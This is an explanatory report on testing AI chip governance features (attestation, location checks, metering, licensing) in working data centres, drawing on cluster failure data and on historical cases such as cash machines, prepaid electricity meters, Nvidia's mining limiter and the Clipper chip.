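# Learning from early field deployment of AI chip governance features

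## What are AI chip governance features, and what counts as deploying one early?

AI chip governance features are functions that let someone other than a chip's operator verify or limit how the operator uses it. They may be built into the chip, its firmware (low-level software that controls the hardware and that the maker can usually update) or supporting software. An AI chip here means a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres, such as an Nvidia data centre GPU.

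Much of the interest in these features comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have had no reliable way to know who holds a chip after it leaves the exporter. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one reported case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Chips that could prove their location, or that stopped working without a valid permit, would have made this harder. Researchers also propose using these features to check compliance with AI regulations and treaties, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model.

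A feature that has never run in a working data centre may fail when a government first depends on it. Running it early on a limited number of chips could reveal faults, but it would also give attackers hardware and code to study.

### How the four features work

Four features recur in the proposals: attestation, location verification, metering and licensing. For example, a chip in a commercial data centre might have a licence that lasts a month. A licensing authority, which could be the chip's maker or a regulator, would renew the licence only if the chip met its requirements.

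The authority first needs to know which chip it is dealing with and what firmware the chip is running. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip that provides this information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The chip generates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, ideally in a dedicated security module. The private key stays inside the module, and the public key goes to the verifier in advance. The chip then takes measurements of itself, such as a record of the firmware it has loaded, and the module signs them with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the measurements came from this chip and that nobody altered them on the way. A failed check alerts the verifier to a problem but doesn't stop the chip from computing, so any penalty has to be imposed by other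 means.

The keys and circuits that produce that signature are the chip's root of trust, and everything else the chip signs is credible only if they are secure. Anyone who extracts the private key can sign false statements that pass every check.

Location verification uses the same key. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. The server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, roughly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The real distance is usually much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delay. If the authority only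 wants to know that the chip is outside China, it needs one landmark for which all of China lies beyond the maximum distance, and it never learns the chip's exact address.

A fast reply proves that the chip (strictly, the key) is nearby, but a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. A failed location check is therefore ambiguous, and somebody has to decide whether to try again, investigate or withhold the licence.

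Metering means counting a chip's use in a way that the operator cannot falsify. The count might cover hours, arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to memory. The chip signs the total and sends it to a regulator or cloud provider, who compares it with what the operator declared. A mismatch gives this verifier reason to ask questions. Even when the totals match, an operator may have spread one job over several data centres or providers so that no single verifier sees all of it, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

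*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three proposed ways to build the meter. The cheapest adapts counters that Nvidia's H100 already has, but these are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. The second uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The third, designed by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each keeping its own count. At 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that a block this small has room for the defences that payment terminals and smartcards have needed.

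Licensing combines these pieces, but here the authority provides the main signature and the chip checks it. In a design like Petrie's, the chip generates a fresh random number and sends it with the renewal request. The authority reviews the attestation, the location result and the terms of the export licence and, if satisfied, signs a new licence containing that number. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed permanently in its circuits, then resets the allowance. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old licence.

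A licence that lasts a month requires a clock that the operator cannot wind back. The version that O'Gara and colleagues describe expires after a set amount of computation, so it depends on the meter instead. Either way, the chip can work without a connection between renewals, which is why this is usually called "offline licensing". CNAS stresses in its working paper that this does not imply a power to shut chips down at will. The authority in the example could decline to renew the licence, but it could not stop the chip mid-month.

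The effect of a licence expiring depends on the design. A RAND Corporation scheme, which Ansari summarises, cuts the chip to 1% of its performance. Petrie's blocks would halt the logic they control and leave the chip useless. Licensing is therefore the feature where a mistake harms the operator most. A wrongful refusal, in which the feature rejects or restricts a chip that complies with the rules, could idle expensive machinery. The opposite error is circumvention, in which a non-compliant chip appears compliant or runs unrestricted.

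### How ready the features are

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed the literature up to 2026 and sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms by feasibility. His four grades follow technology readiness levels, a nine-point engineering scale. "Currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9) means functional prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" (4 to 6) means the mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" (2 to 3) covers technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes, and "speculative" (1) covers concepts that no one has a clear way to build.

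| Feature and version | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|
| Location verification by timing, in software | Near-term |
| Location verification in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Attestation built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access to the chip | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Licensing enforced by the hardware | Requires R&D |

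None of the four features reaches the top grade, which goes to things like cloud billing records, physical inspection and export controls themselves.

Attestation scores no higher than near-term, even though Nvidia already sells chips that do it, because in governance the chip's owner may be the attacker. By contrast, when Google remotely checks that the chips in its own data centres are uncompromised, the owner wants the check to work. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, which would mostly look for flaws in software and licence logic, well-resourced groups that could physically attack selected chips, and states with specialised laboratories. Existing features offer some protection against commercial firms and much less against the other two.

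The grades come from one author's reading of published work, and he took the more conservative view where sources disagreed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also says that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals, but it takes that judgement from feasibility taxonomies of this kind, so it adds little independent support. Proponents tend to be more optimistic. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) says that much of the required functionality is already on the market and that leading firms could close the gaps, mainly in physical security, in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites CNAS for that range and for a further four years before the new chips are in wide enough use. If the work had begun in 2026, the chips would reach that point between 2031 and 2034.

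A trial in the next year or two could deploy attestation and software location checks in data centres in something close to their final form. It could include metering and licensing only as firmware on existing chips, and faults in that firmware may reveal little about a later version built into the silicon.

### Five stages of use

Claims that a feature "exists" or "has been tested" often blur very different situations. It helps to follow the monthly licence through five stages:

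1. Laboratory prototype. Engineers show on their own bench that a device accepts a valid licence and rejects an invalid one.
2. Red-team test. The feature's owner pays or authorises a group of attackers to defeat the licence check, so as to learn its weaknesses first. No customer's work depends on the hardware.
3. Observation-only deployment. Chips in working data centres go through renewal every month and record what they would have done. A chip that fails keeps running at full speed.
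4. Enforcement at a few sites. On a bounded set of working chips, a failed renewal really does slow or stop the chip, but no government has yet staked a policy on the result.
5. General reliance. A government permits exports or signs an agreement that it would otherwise refuse, because it trusts the feature.

"Early deployment", or limited deployment, covers both observation-only deployment and enforcement at a few sites. Both expose the feature to real workloads, technicians and networks before anyone depends on it. During observation, a wrongful refusal is only logged, and an operator has little reason to cheat a check that cannot hurt him. Enforcement has real consequences for operators, which gives them a motive to cheat.

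The most ambitious designs are still at the laboratory stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip with a "guarantee processor" that could handle metering, licensing and location checks under rules that can change later. According to the LessWrong forum post *can hardware save us from software*, developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but the technology was not ready for deployment and no flexHEG project was active when the post appeared.

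### The argument for starting early

CNAS's January 2024 report contains the main proposal for a staged rollout. It distinguishes three settings by how users are likely to behave: minimally adversarial, covertly adversarial and openly adversarial. As the labels suggest, users in the first have little reason to attack the mechanisms, those in the second would attack them only in secret, and those in the third would attack them openly. Governments would rely on the mechanisms in the least adversarial setting first, then in each harder one. The Commerce Department would grant export licences for different regions according to the chip's security features.

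In the short term, firmware updates would put an early operating licence on exported chips. Chips would next become tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves lasting traces, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would come closer to being fully tamper-proof and need fewer visits. CNAS also wants the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to run red-team exercises and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's AI chips.

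CNAS suggests using the early firmware licence on chips already due to go to places with a high risk of diversion. This is a reasonable extra precaution on sales that would happen anyway. But it exposes the weakest version of the feature to some of the people with the most reason to defeat it, which is nearly the opposite of starting in easy settings and moving to hard ones.

Other proponents argue mainly from lead times. O'Gara and colleagues observe that changes to AI hardware take so long to reach production that research cannot wait for a crisis. They see the purpose of this research as creating tools that governments may later choose whether to use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chips without any attestation capability will stay in service for a substantial period after new ones have it, so every year of delay adds to the stock of chips that no scheme can cover. *Toward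 a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing offline licensing now, in parallel with flexHEGs, both to reduce near-term risk and to prepare for stronger mechanisms. CNAS notes that once the features are in the chips, they "need not be used immediately".

These arguments support installing the features in time, but they do not establish that a field trial is a good way to learn about them. A government could build licensing into every new chip and leave it switched off, which would address the worry about lead times but teach almost nothing about how renewal works in practice. The case for learning from early deployment rests on a separate claim, also from CNAS, that the mechanisms need substantial testing before anyone relies on them in more adversarial places. CNAS does not say how much of that testing has to happen in working data centres and how much a laboratory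 or a red team could do.

The same proponents warn against haste. In its December 2024 working paper, CNAS considers country-level location verification ready to implement immediately, but cautions that rushing out other mechanisms without research and testing could force acute trade-offs between security and usability. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari worries that proposals that ignore attackers may create a false sense of security and so delay better ones. That danger is greatest if officials treat a trial without incidents as proof that a feature is secure and immediately start relying on it widely.

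### What a deployment might reveal

The discoveries that a deployment could produce fall into three kinds, and they come to light in different ways.

A bug is a mistake in the feature's own code or circuits that produces a wrong result even when everything around the feature behaves as the designers expected. For example, a licence check might miscount the days in February and lock the chip a day early. Anyone running the same code under the same conditions would see the same error, inside or outside a laboratory.

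An operating failure happens when the feature works as designed but conditions around it keep it from serving its purpose. A firewall change might cut the chip off from the renewal server over a holiday weekend, or a technician might replace a faulty board and install a chip that the authority has not registered. Chips in large clusters break often, so O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem for schemes that tie a fixed group of chips together.

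A circumvention path is a way to make a noncompliant chip appear compliant or run unrestricted. It may begin as an ordinary coding mistake. If the February error instead let an expired licence pass, an operator could exploit it, and it would count as a circumvention path rather than a bug.

Bugs and operating failures are usually easy to notice, because an honest operator whose chip has stopped will complain, and in observation-only mode the log will contain a refusal that nobody can explain. But an operator who has found a way to circumvent a feature has strong reason to keep quiet, and the chip's records will look like those of a compliant chip.

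## What can go wrong in a working data centre that a laboratory test would miss?

Clusters that train large AI models break down several times a day even without governance features. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training job on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for firmware upgrades and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. GPU faults caused 268 of the unexpected stops, or 64%, by the counts in the paper's table, though the paper's text gives 58.7%. Automated systems handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

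*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, the Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, so individual servers have become more reliable, but clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes, nearly three times what their 32,000-GPU rate would imply. A restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of useful training in every 18, or 44%. Their remedy is to restart only the part of the cluster that contains the fault, which raises the share to 80%.

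In a data centre, a governance feature has to work on chips that have just crashed, restarted or changed firmware, usually when nobody is watching.

### Attestation

Nvidia already runs an attestation service for customers who want proof that a GPU will protect their data. The verifier compares the GPU's signed report with a list of correct measurements for each approved version of the driver and firmware. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* names a version missing from the list as a common error. This could easily happen if an operator installs an urgent security patch before the verifier's staff have updated the list. The chip would then fail attestation even though the patch had made it more secure.

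Attestation can also wrongly reject a chip that has been repaired. Nvidia's H100 generation can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and carry on working normally, but the repair changes the measurements that attestation checks. Drivers older than a certain release don't recognise the change as legitimate, so the repaired chip fails attestation. Nvidia issued an advisory explaining that such a failure may not mean that anyone has compromised the chip. To find the problem in advance, a laboratory would have had to test a repaired chip with an older driver. That combination is easy to leave out of a test plan, but it is unremarkable in a data centre, where memory faults were the largest single cause of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job.

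A replacement board may arrive with newer firmware than the rest of the cluster. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a machine on firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the verifier has approved only 1.7.1, the technician cannot fix the mismatch by downgrading. A single unsupported board can also affect the whole system. Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia, and with one of Intel's client programs, one unsupported GPU produces an error for the entire machine (Intel, 2026).

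The verifier may also be unreachable. Intel's service issues no result if Nvidia's verifier times out, and the random number that ties the reply to the request can expire during a long delay. Intel recommends that customers' software retry. Operators can run a verifier on their own premises, but it still has to fetch the reference list and certificate statuses from Nvidia. Requests can also fail because a vendor changes its service. Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025, so client software that had worked for months could fail that day even if nothing had changed at the data centre.

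### Metering

A meter has to keep its count when the chip loses power. O'Gara and colleagues note that flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow to write and wears out, so they suggest saving the count once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save if the power fails. If the capacitor doesn't work, each power cut could erase up to an hour of use, and an accidental crash could leave the same gap in the record as a deliberate power cut. The chip could instead round the count up each time it starts, but this would record work that honest operators never did. Restarts are common enough for the choice to matter. On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, 11% of interruptions were system reboots or kernel faults, which Meta usually cleared by rebooting the server.

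An accurate meter reading can also differ from the operator's figure. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, the job returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since, and the meter counts that work twice. Suppose a treaty limits a training run to 10^26 operations, and a developer plans one of 9.5 × 10^25. If failures force the cluster to repeat 6% of the work, the meter will show a violation, at about 1.01 × 10^26, even though the developer trained the model it declared.

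Petrie, as reported by O'Gara and colleagues, argues for counting clock cycles because they are easy to track and hard to falsify. But a chip's clock keeps running while the chip waits for data. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system of 12,288 GPUs that achieved 55.2% of the chips' theoretical peak in useful model computation. A regulator who multiplied clock cycles by peak speed would overestimate the computation in such a run by a factor of about 1.8.

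A check can allow some tolerance for variation between honest runs, but a tolerance of 10% on 16,384 GPUs could hide the full-time work of about 1,600 of them. Setting the tolerance well requires knowing how much honest runs vary, which depends on failure rates, software and how often the operator saves checkpoints.

### Licensing

Clock drift is probably a small threat to a monthly licence, because a clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains less than a minute in a month. A clock that resets after losing power is a more serious problem, because the chip may no longer be able to check whether its licence has expired. O'Gara and colleagues propose correcting the clock for changes in temperature and pressure, and possibly deleting the chip's keys if the sensors report something abnormal. A broken cooling pump might then set off the same response as an attack, leaving a legitimate chip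 unable to identify itself.

Training runs last for weeks or months, so a monthly licence will often expire during one. If every chip received its licence on the day the cluster opened, they would all need new ones at the same time, and an outage of the signing service that week could stop the whole cluster. The authority could spread renewals over the month, which for 16,384 chips means one about every two and a half minutes. An outage would then affect only a few chips at first, but the first of them would be due within minutes, and one may be enough to stall the job. Renewing each licence several days early would help more, although a cyberattack or a legal dispute could block renewals for longer than that.

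Some sites have no outside connection. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading AI developers want to isolate their systems from outside networks to protect their models. A timing-based location check cannot work there without some exception, and staff would have to carry licences in by a controlled route. If the chip must first produce a random number, staff have to carry that number out before bringing a licence in, and a chip that restarts in between may lose the number and reject a genuine licence. O'Gara and colleagues also describe numbered licences, where the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. This avoids the outward trip, but if staff load two batches in the wrong order, the chip will reject the earlier one.

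Replacing a chip causes trouble even at a well-connected site, because each licence names one chip and the substitute can't use the broken chip's licence. Published figures on how often a failure leads to a swap vary widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a separate 256-GPU study in which restarting the training processes resolved 73%. If just a quarter of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training had ended in a swap, Meta would have replaced about two chips a day. Each substitute would need registration, approved firmware and a valid licence before the job could safely use it.

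### One refused chip among 16,384

Suppose a memory fault disables one GPU at night in a cluster the size of Meta's, and automated software replaces it with a spare that has been idle for six weeks. Nobody has renewed the spare's monthly licence, so under the RAND design it runs at 1% of its normal performance.

The job restarts because the standby works, but in synchronous training every GPU must finish its share of a step before any can start the next. A normal step in Meta's large jobs takes about 20 seconds. If most of that is computation, a chip running 100 times slower would stretch the step to about half an hour, and the other 16,383 GPUs would spend nearly all of that time waiting. Each hour of this would waste almost 16,384 GPU-hours, close to two years of work for a single GPU.

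If a standby GPU has missed its licence renewal and runs slowly when it joins a training run, the operator may not suspect the licence first. During the Llama 3 training run, Meta found that one slow GPU could hold up thousands of others, and that the problem often looked like slow communication. Its engineers built tools to find such GPUs, but a healthy GPU with a lapsed licence might then pass every hardware test. A licence that stopped the GPU completely would probably do less harm here, because the software would detect the failure and try another standby within minutes. Switching would not help if all the standbys had missed the same renewal.

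The standby's refusal was correct under the rules, but a mistake in the signing service would cause the same stall if it led to the rejection of a chip whose paperwork was in order. Similarly, O'Gara and colleagues say that false alarms from tamper sensors could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips, even if they are rare for each chip.

### How exemptions become circumvention paths

After a night like that, the operator would want to prevent a repeat. It might ask for a long grace period, for standbys that need no licence, or for chips that keep running when the signing service doesn't respond. Before an important run, it might ask to switch the check off. There is no public record of how operators respond to licence failures on AI chips, but these are sensible requests from a company that has broken no rules and is losing thousands of GPU-hours.

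A dishonest operator can request the same exceptions as an honest one and give the same reasons. If chips keep running whenever the signing service is unreachable, an operator can avoid the check by keeping the service unreachable. If standbys need no licence, a smuggler has a reason to describe working chips as standbys. Similarly, when Microsoft tightened its signing rules for Windows drivers, it made exceptions so that older drivers would still work, and Cisco Talos' *Old certificate new signature* describes how these exceptions became a way round the rules.

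Refusing all exemptions would be hard to sustain, because it would make the authority responsible for every stalled job. It would be better to issue exemptions that each name a chip and expire within days, and to count how many are issued. Nvidia's service already has an outcome between acceptance and rejection. It produces a warning when a certificate is on hold, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. An authority could use warnings in the same way, to give the operator time for repairs while leaving a record. It would still have to notice when one operator's chips received far more warnings than everyone else's.

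### Faults that wait for a date

On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual reality headsets stopped working because a digital certificate had expired that day. Oculus used the certificate to prove that a piece of its software was genuine, and every copy of that software had passed the same check the day before. According to Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018), the failure affected all Rift headsets.

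Oculus then found that the expired certificate also blocked its normal way of sending updates, so early the next morning it posted a patch on its website and told customers to install it by hand. Tom's Hardware's *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (2018) advised readers to disable their antivirus software if it got in the way, so restoring a headset disabled by one security check could mean switching off another.

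Google had a similar failure on 9 March 2025, this time with certificates for the devices themselves. TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning* explains that each Chromecast (a device that plays video on a television) contains a key pair from the factory, which apps use to confirm that Google made it. An AI chip would prove its identity in a similar way. When a certificate needed for the check expired, apps rejected genuine devices as untrusted. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* reports that devices had to be online to receive the repair. That requirement would be a problem for an isolated data centre.

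These cases don't prove that field trials find more than laboratories do. The headsets and Chromecasts were already in people's homes, and years of normal use gave no warning. A six-month trial of AI chips would miss a failure caused by a certificate expiring in the seventh month. In a sample result from Intel's documentation, the certificates behind Nvidia's reference lists expire in October and December 2027.

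Microsoft's *Security advisory 2749655 and timestamping* (2012) describes software that the company had signed incorrectly between June and August of that year. The signatures worked at first but would have become invalid when the signing key expired. Microsoft caught the problem before then. A laboratory can find this kind of fault if someone thinks to set the clock forward or inspect the signatures.

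### What simulation and private clusters would find

Engineers could reproduce most of the faults above without customers, by cutting the connection to a verifier, interrupting the power while a chip is saving its count, or loading licences in the wrong order. This technique, called fault injection, works well on large systems. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of training jobs, each on hundreds of GPUs, to test a tool that finds the server responsible for a stall. The tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

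A private cluster adds real hardware failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, enough to test the replacement procedure several times. Running the cluster for months would also expose faults that build up slowly. Feedbagel's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Issue* summarises a bug report in which the standard command for checking on Nvidia GPUs stopped responding after about 66 days without a restart, a fault that a month-long test would have missed.

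| Fault | Cheapest test likely to find it |
|---|---|
| Verifier or signing service goes offline | Fault injection |
| Certificate expires | Simulation with the clock set forward |
| Power cut erases part of a count | Fault injection on real chips |
| Meter and operator disagree about useful work | Long training run on a private cluster |
| Thousands of chips renew at once | Simulated load, if engineers guess the pattern correctly |
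| Unusual mix of repairs, drivers and firmware | Observation-only deployment at several sites |
| Staff forget to register spares | Observation-only deployment |
| Operators demand exemptions or disable the check | Enforcement at a few sites |

Fault injection can only test failures that somebody has thought of, and the most common failures change over time. Problems with devices on the PCIe connection, which links GPUs and storage to the rest of a server, were negligible in Meta's earlier training but caused 18% of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job. Meta traced part of the increase to a firmware bug that left storage drives unable to accept new data. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), heavy training loads can also expose defects in chips that would probably pass the manufacturer's stress tests.

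Tests on small clusters also miss rare faults and the effects of size. Meta traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, some of which were silently producing wrong results. If its cluster had about 4,000 servers, a private cluster of 504 GPUs would probably contain none like these. Some delays also grow faster than the cluster. Setting up communication between GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000, roughly twelve times as long for six times as many. A renewal system that worked smoothly on 500 chips might behave very differently on 100,000. Chip makers and AI developers could test at that size on their own machines, but even Meta said it could not afford to repeat its largest experiments to filter out noise.

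Laboratory tests can find most bugs and many operating failures, so a government that used a field trial to find them would be exposing the feature for little reason. A field trial is mainly useful for learning how equipment varies between sites and how the people who run those sites behave. Staff at a test cluster have no customers waiting and no reason to hide anything from the authority. Observation-only mode can show how staff at working sites handle spares, repairs and updates, but only enforcement would show how hard they push for exemptions.

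## What happened when comparable features were first used in earnest?

No government has yet relied on a governance feature in an AI chip, so evidence about first use has to come from older devices. Four of them, cash machines, prepaid electricity meters, a graphics card and an encryption chip, limited what their users could do. The fifth, a torpedo, did not, but the US Navy kept part of it so secret that it was barely tested. Designers of governance features may also be tempted to let secrecy limit testing.

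### Cash machines

Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) examines how thieves took money from cash machines, mostly in Britain. The banks used a secret key to turn each account number into a PIN. The better-equipped banks kept that key in a security module, which Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, describes as basically a PC in a safe. Equipment designers and official evaluators had concentrated on attackers with the skills of a government signals agency, and had assumed that the banks would install and run the equipment almost without error.

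Real thieves rarely needed such skills. A clerk at one bank issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. To cut costs, another bank dropped the rule that two employees must jointly control unissued cards and PINs, and its losses rose tenfold. Anderson lists many technical weaknesses in the banks' encryption products, but only two had led to losses, and he thinks both could equally be called implementation failures.

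Some faults took years to surface. One make of machine paid out ten banknotes when anyone typed a certain test code. A bank printed the code in its branch manual, and three years later there was a sudden run of losses. A large British bank stored encrypted PINs on its cards without tying them to the account, and criminals took 15 years to work out how to exploit this. The technical repairs were fairly easy. A software patch disabled the test code, and Visa recommended a fix for the PIN flaw, although some banks never adopted it. The management failures were harder to repair. At the bank where losses rose tenfold, managers who knew the cause kept quiet to protect their careers.

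British banks learned less from years of use than they should have, because they dismissed the evidence. When customers reported withdrawals they had not made, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a relative had robbed them. Thefts by bank staff usually showed up near the victim's home. The banks took this pattern as proof that customers had been careless, arguing that a computer fault would produce withdrawals scattered around the country. In June 1992 a minister put the error rate at no more than two in three million transactions. The admitted rate then rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high, under pressure from a lawsuit in which Anderson advised the customers.

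American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was cheating. False claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, and Anderson credits the rule with encouraging better security.

A licensing authority could easily repeat the British mistake by assuming that every rejected chip belongs to a cheat. It could then run a trial for years without learning about its wrongful refusals. Operators would need a way to contest a refusal before someone other than the authority. Somebody would also have to read the logs. Most security modules gave a warning when a programmer was experimenting with them, but few banks wrote the software to detect it.

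### Prepaid electricity meters

A prepaid meter is the closest of the five to a licensed chip, because it works much like the offline licence that expires after a set amount of computation. The customer buys a 20-digit number, which is an encrypted instruction to supply, for example, 50 kilowatt-hours. The number is encrypted with a key unique to her meter, and should work only in that meter and only once. The meter cuts the power when the credit runs out, and it needs no connection to the electricity company.

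South Africa introduced prepaid meters in 1989, according to *Standardisation of prepayment systems in South Africa, 1993-1996* (Bezuidenhoudt, Galatis and Johnson, 1996). The rollout was quick. *Prepayment History*, by the state electricity company Eskom, dates the first national specification to 1990 and puts the company's contract at 200,000 meters for 1993 and 300,000 per year after that. Anderson, who consulted on the programme, describes what went wrong in *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*.

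One expensive failure came from dips in the supply voltage. The environmental standards came from developed countries, and nobody had specified a test for dips. When the voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts, one make of meter jumped to maximum credit. Children in Soweto noticed and were soon causing dips on purpose to credit every meter in the neighbourhood. Fixing the fault meant pulling out and reprogramming 100,000 meters, and the company responsible almost went bankrupt.

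When lightning destroyed a prepayment meter, customers received credit for whatever amount they said was left on it. Some began wrecking their meters to imitate lightning damage, and one make gave unlimited credit if they destroyed the right circuits. Grace periods for chip licences carry the same risk, because dishonest users can benefit from them as much as honest ones.

Other problems came from behaviour the designers had not planned for. Early meters accepted numbers only from a neighbourhood shop that held the local key, but many South Africans commuted long distances and wanted to buy electricity near work. The designers had to add a way to send meter keys from one shop's machine to another's. Thieves also stole vending machines and sold electricity in competition with the utility. Stopping them generally meant changing the keys in all the local meters.

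Anderson concludes that "you absolutely need prolonged field testing". The voltage fault is good evidence for this. Any laboratory could have reproduced the dip in an afternoon, but the need for that test became clear only when the meters were used in Soweto. A smaller first batch of 1,000 meters would have had the same fault but required a recall one hundredth of the size. With fewer households watching their meters, though, the fault might have taken longer to discover.

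The designers knew about the meters' other expensive fault from the start, so a trial would have revealed nothing new about it. Each number includes the minute of purchase, and the format had room to count minutes only from 1 January 1993 to 24 November 2024. The designers considered counting in two-minute steps, which would have added 31 years, but that would have made it awkward to sell several numbers for one meter at once. As the date approached, more than 60 million meters in almost 100 countries used the standard, and Anderson expected the update to cost utilities hundreds of millions.

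Nobody had to remove a meter for this repair, because the designers had made the count reset when the key changed, but the work was still slow. Cape Town allowed two years for its 637,414 meters, according to Engineering News' *Johannesburg starts prepaid meter update before it all goes dark next year*. Eskom had prepared 6.6 million of its 6.9 million meters by the end of July 2024, less than four months before the deadline, as Burger (2024) reported in *Only 300 000 Eskom prepaid meters still to be precoded*.

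### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. The announcement mentions no outside testing. A company spokesman, quoted by TechPowerUp, said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

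The card went on sale on 25 February. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* describes how, within weeks, Nvidia itself released a driver for software developers containing internal code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. The handshake may have worked exactly as designed, because the driver was genuine Nvidia software, and checking for the maker's signature doesn't protect a chip if the maker signs the wrong code.

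Nvidia then released a revised limiter and eventually put it on every card in the series except one. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that NiceHash, a mining software company, reached 70% of full speed in August 2021 and 100% in May 2022. Independent testers confirmed the result. If the limiter left miners with about half their speed, the 70% stage recovered two fifths of what they had lost. Another program used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. NiceHash soon reached 90% on two newer models with a third version of the limiter as well (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

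According to a later TechPowerUp article, the limiter was a failure, and miners stopped buying only when cryptocurrency prices crashed and Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. This may be a little harsh, because many miners went without part of their cards' speed for months, which must have made the cards less attractive to them. A delay that long could be worth having in export control.

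The case shows how quickly people who hold the hardware can circumvent a restriction when they profit directly from doing so. NiceHash was a software company without the resources of a state laboratory. But the limiter had to recognise one kind of program while letting everything else run at full speed, which is a less well-defined task than checking a signature on a licence. Its defeat in stages is therefore stronger evidence about limits on particular workloads than about licensing, though the driver mistake is relevant to both.

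NiceHash also announced each success because it wanted miners to use its software. A smuggler who had unlocked a shipment of AI chips would have no such reason to announce it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Two government bodies would each hold half of each chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen to a call. Each chip had to send a block of data from which the police could recover the key to that call. The receiving chip checked the block and would not decrypt the call if the check failed. Clipper was therefore a governance feature enforced against the device's owner.

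The encryption algorithm was secret, but the government allowed a small panel of outside cryptographers to examine it, and in July 1993 they reported finding no significant weakness. Their interim report covered only the algorithm, and they left the rest of the system for later.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, then tested prototype cards that used the same scheme. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he showed that a user could keep the strong encryption while sending a block that passed the check but was useless to the police. The check was 16 bits long, so one false block in 65,536 would pass. Finding one took about 42 minutes on average with his equipment, which was too slow for an ordinary phone call but might be acceptable for email. The flaw became public a little over a year after the government announced the chip.

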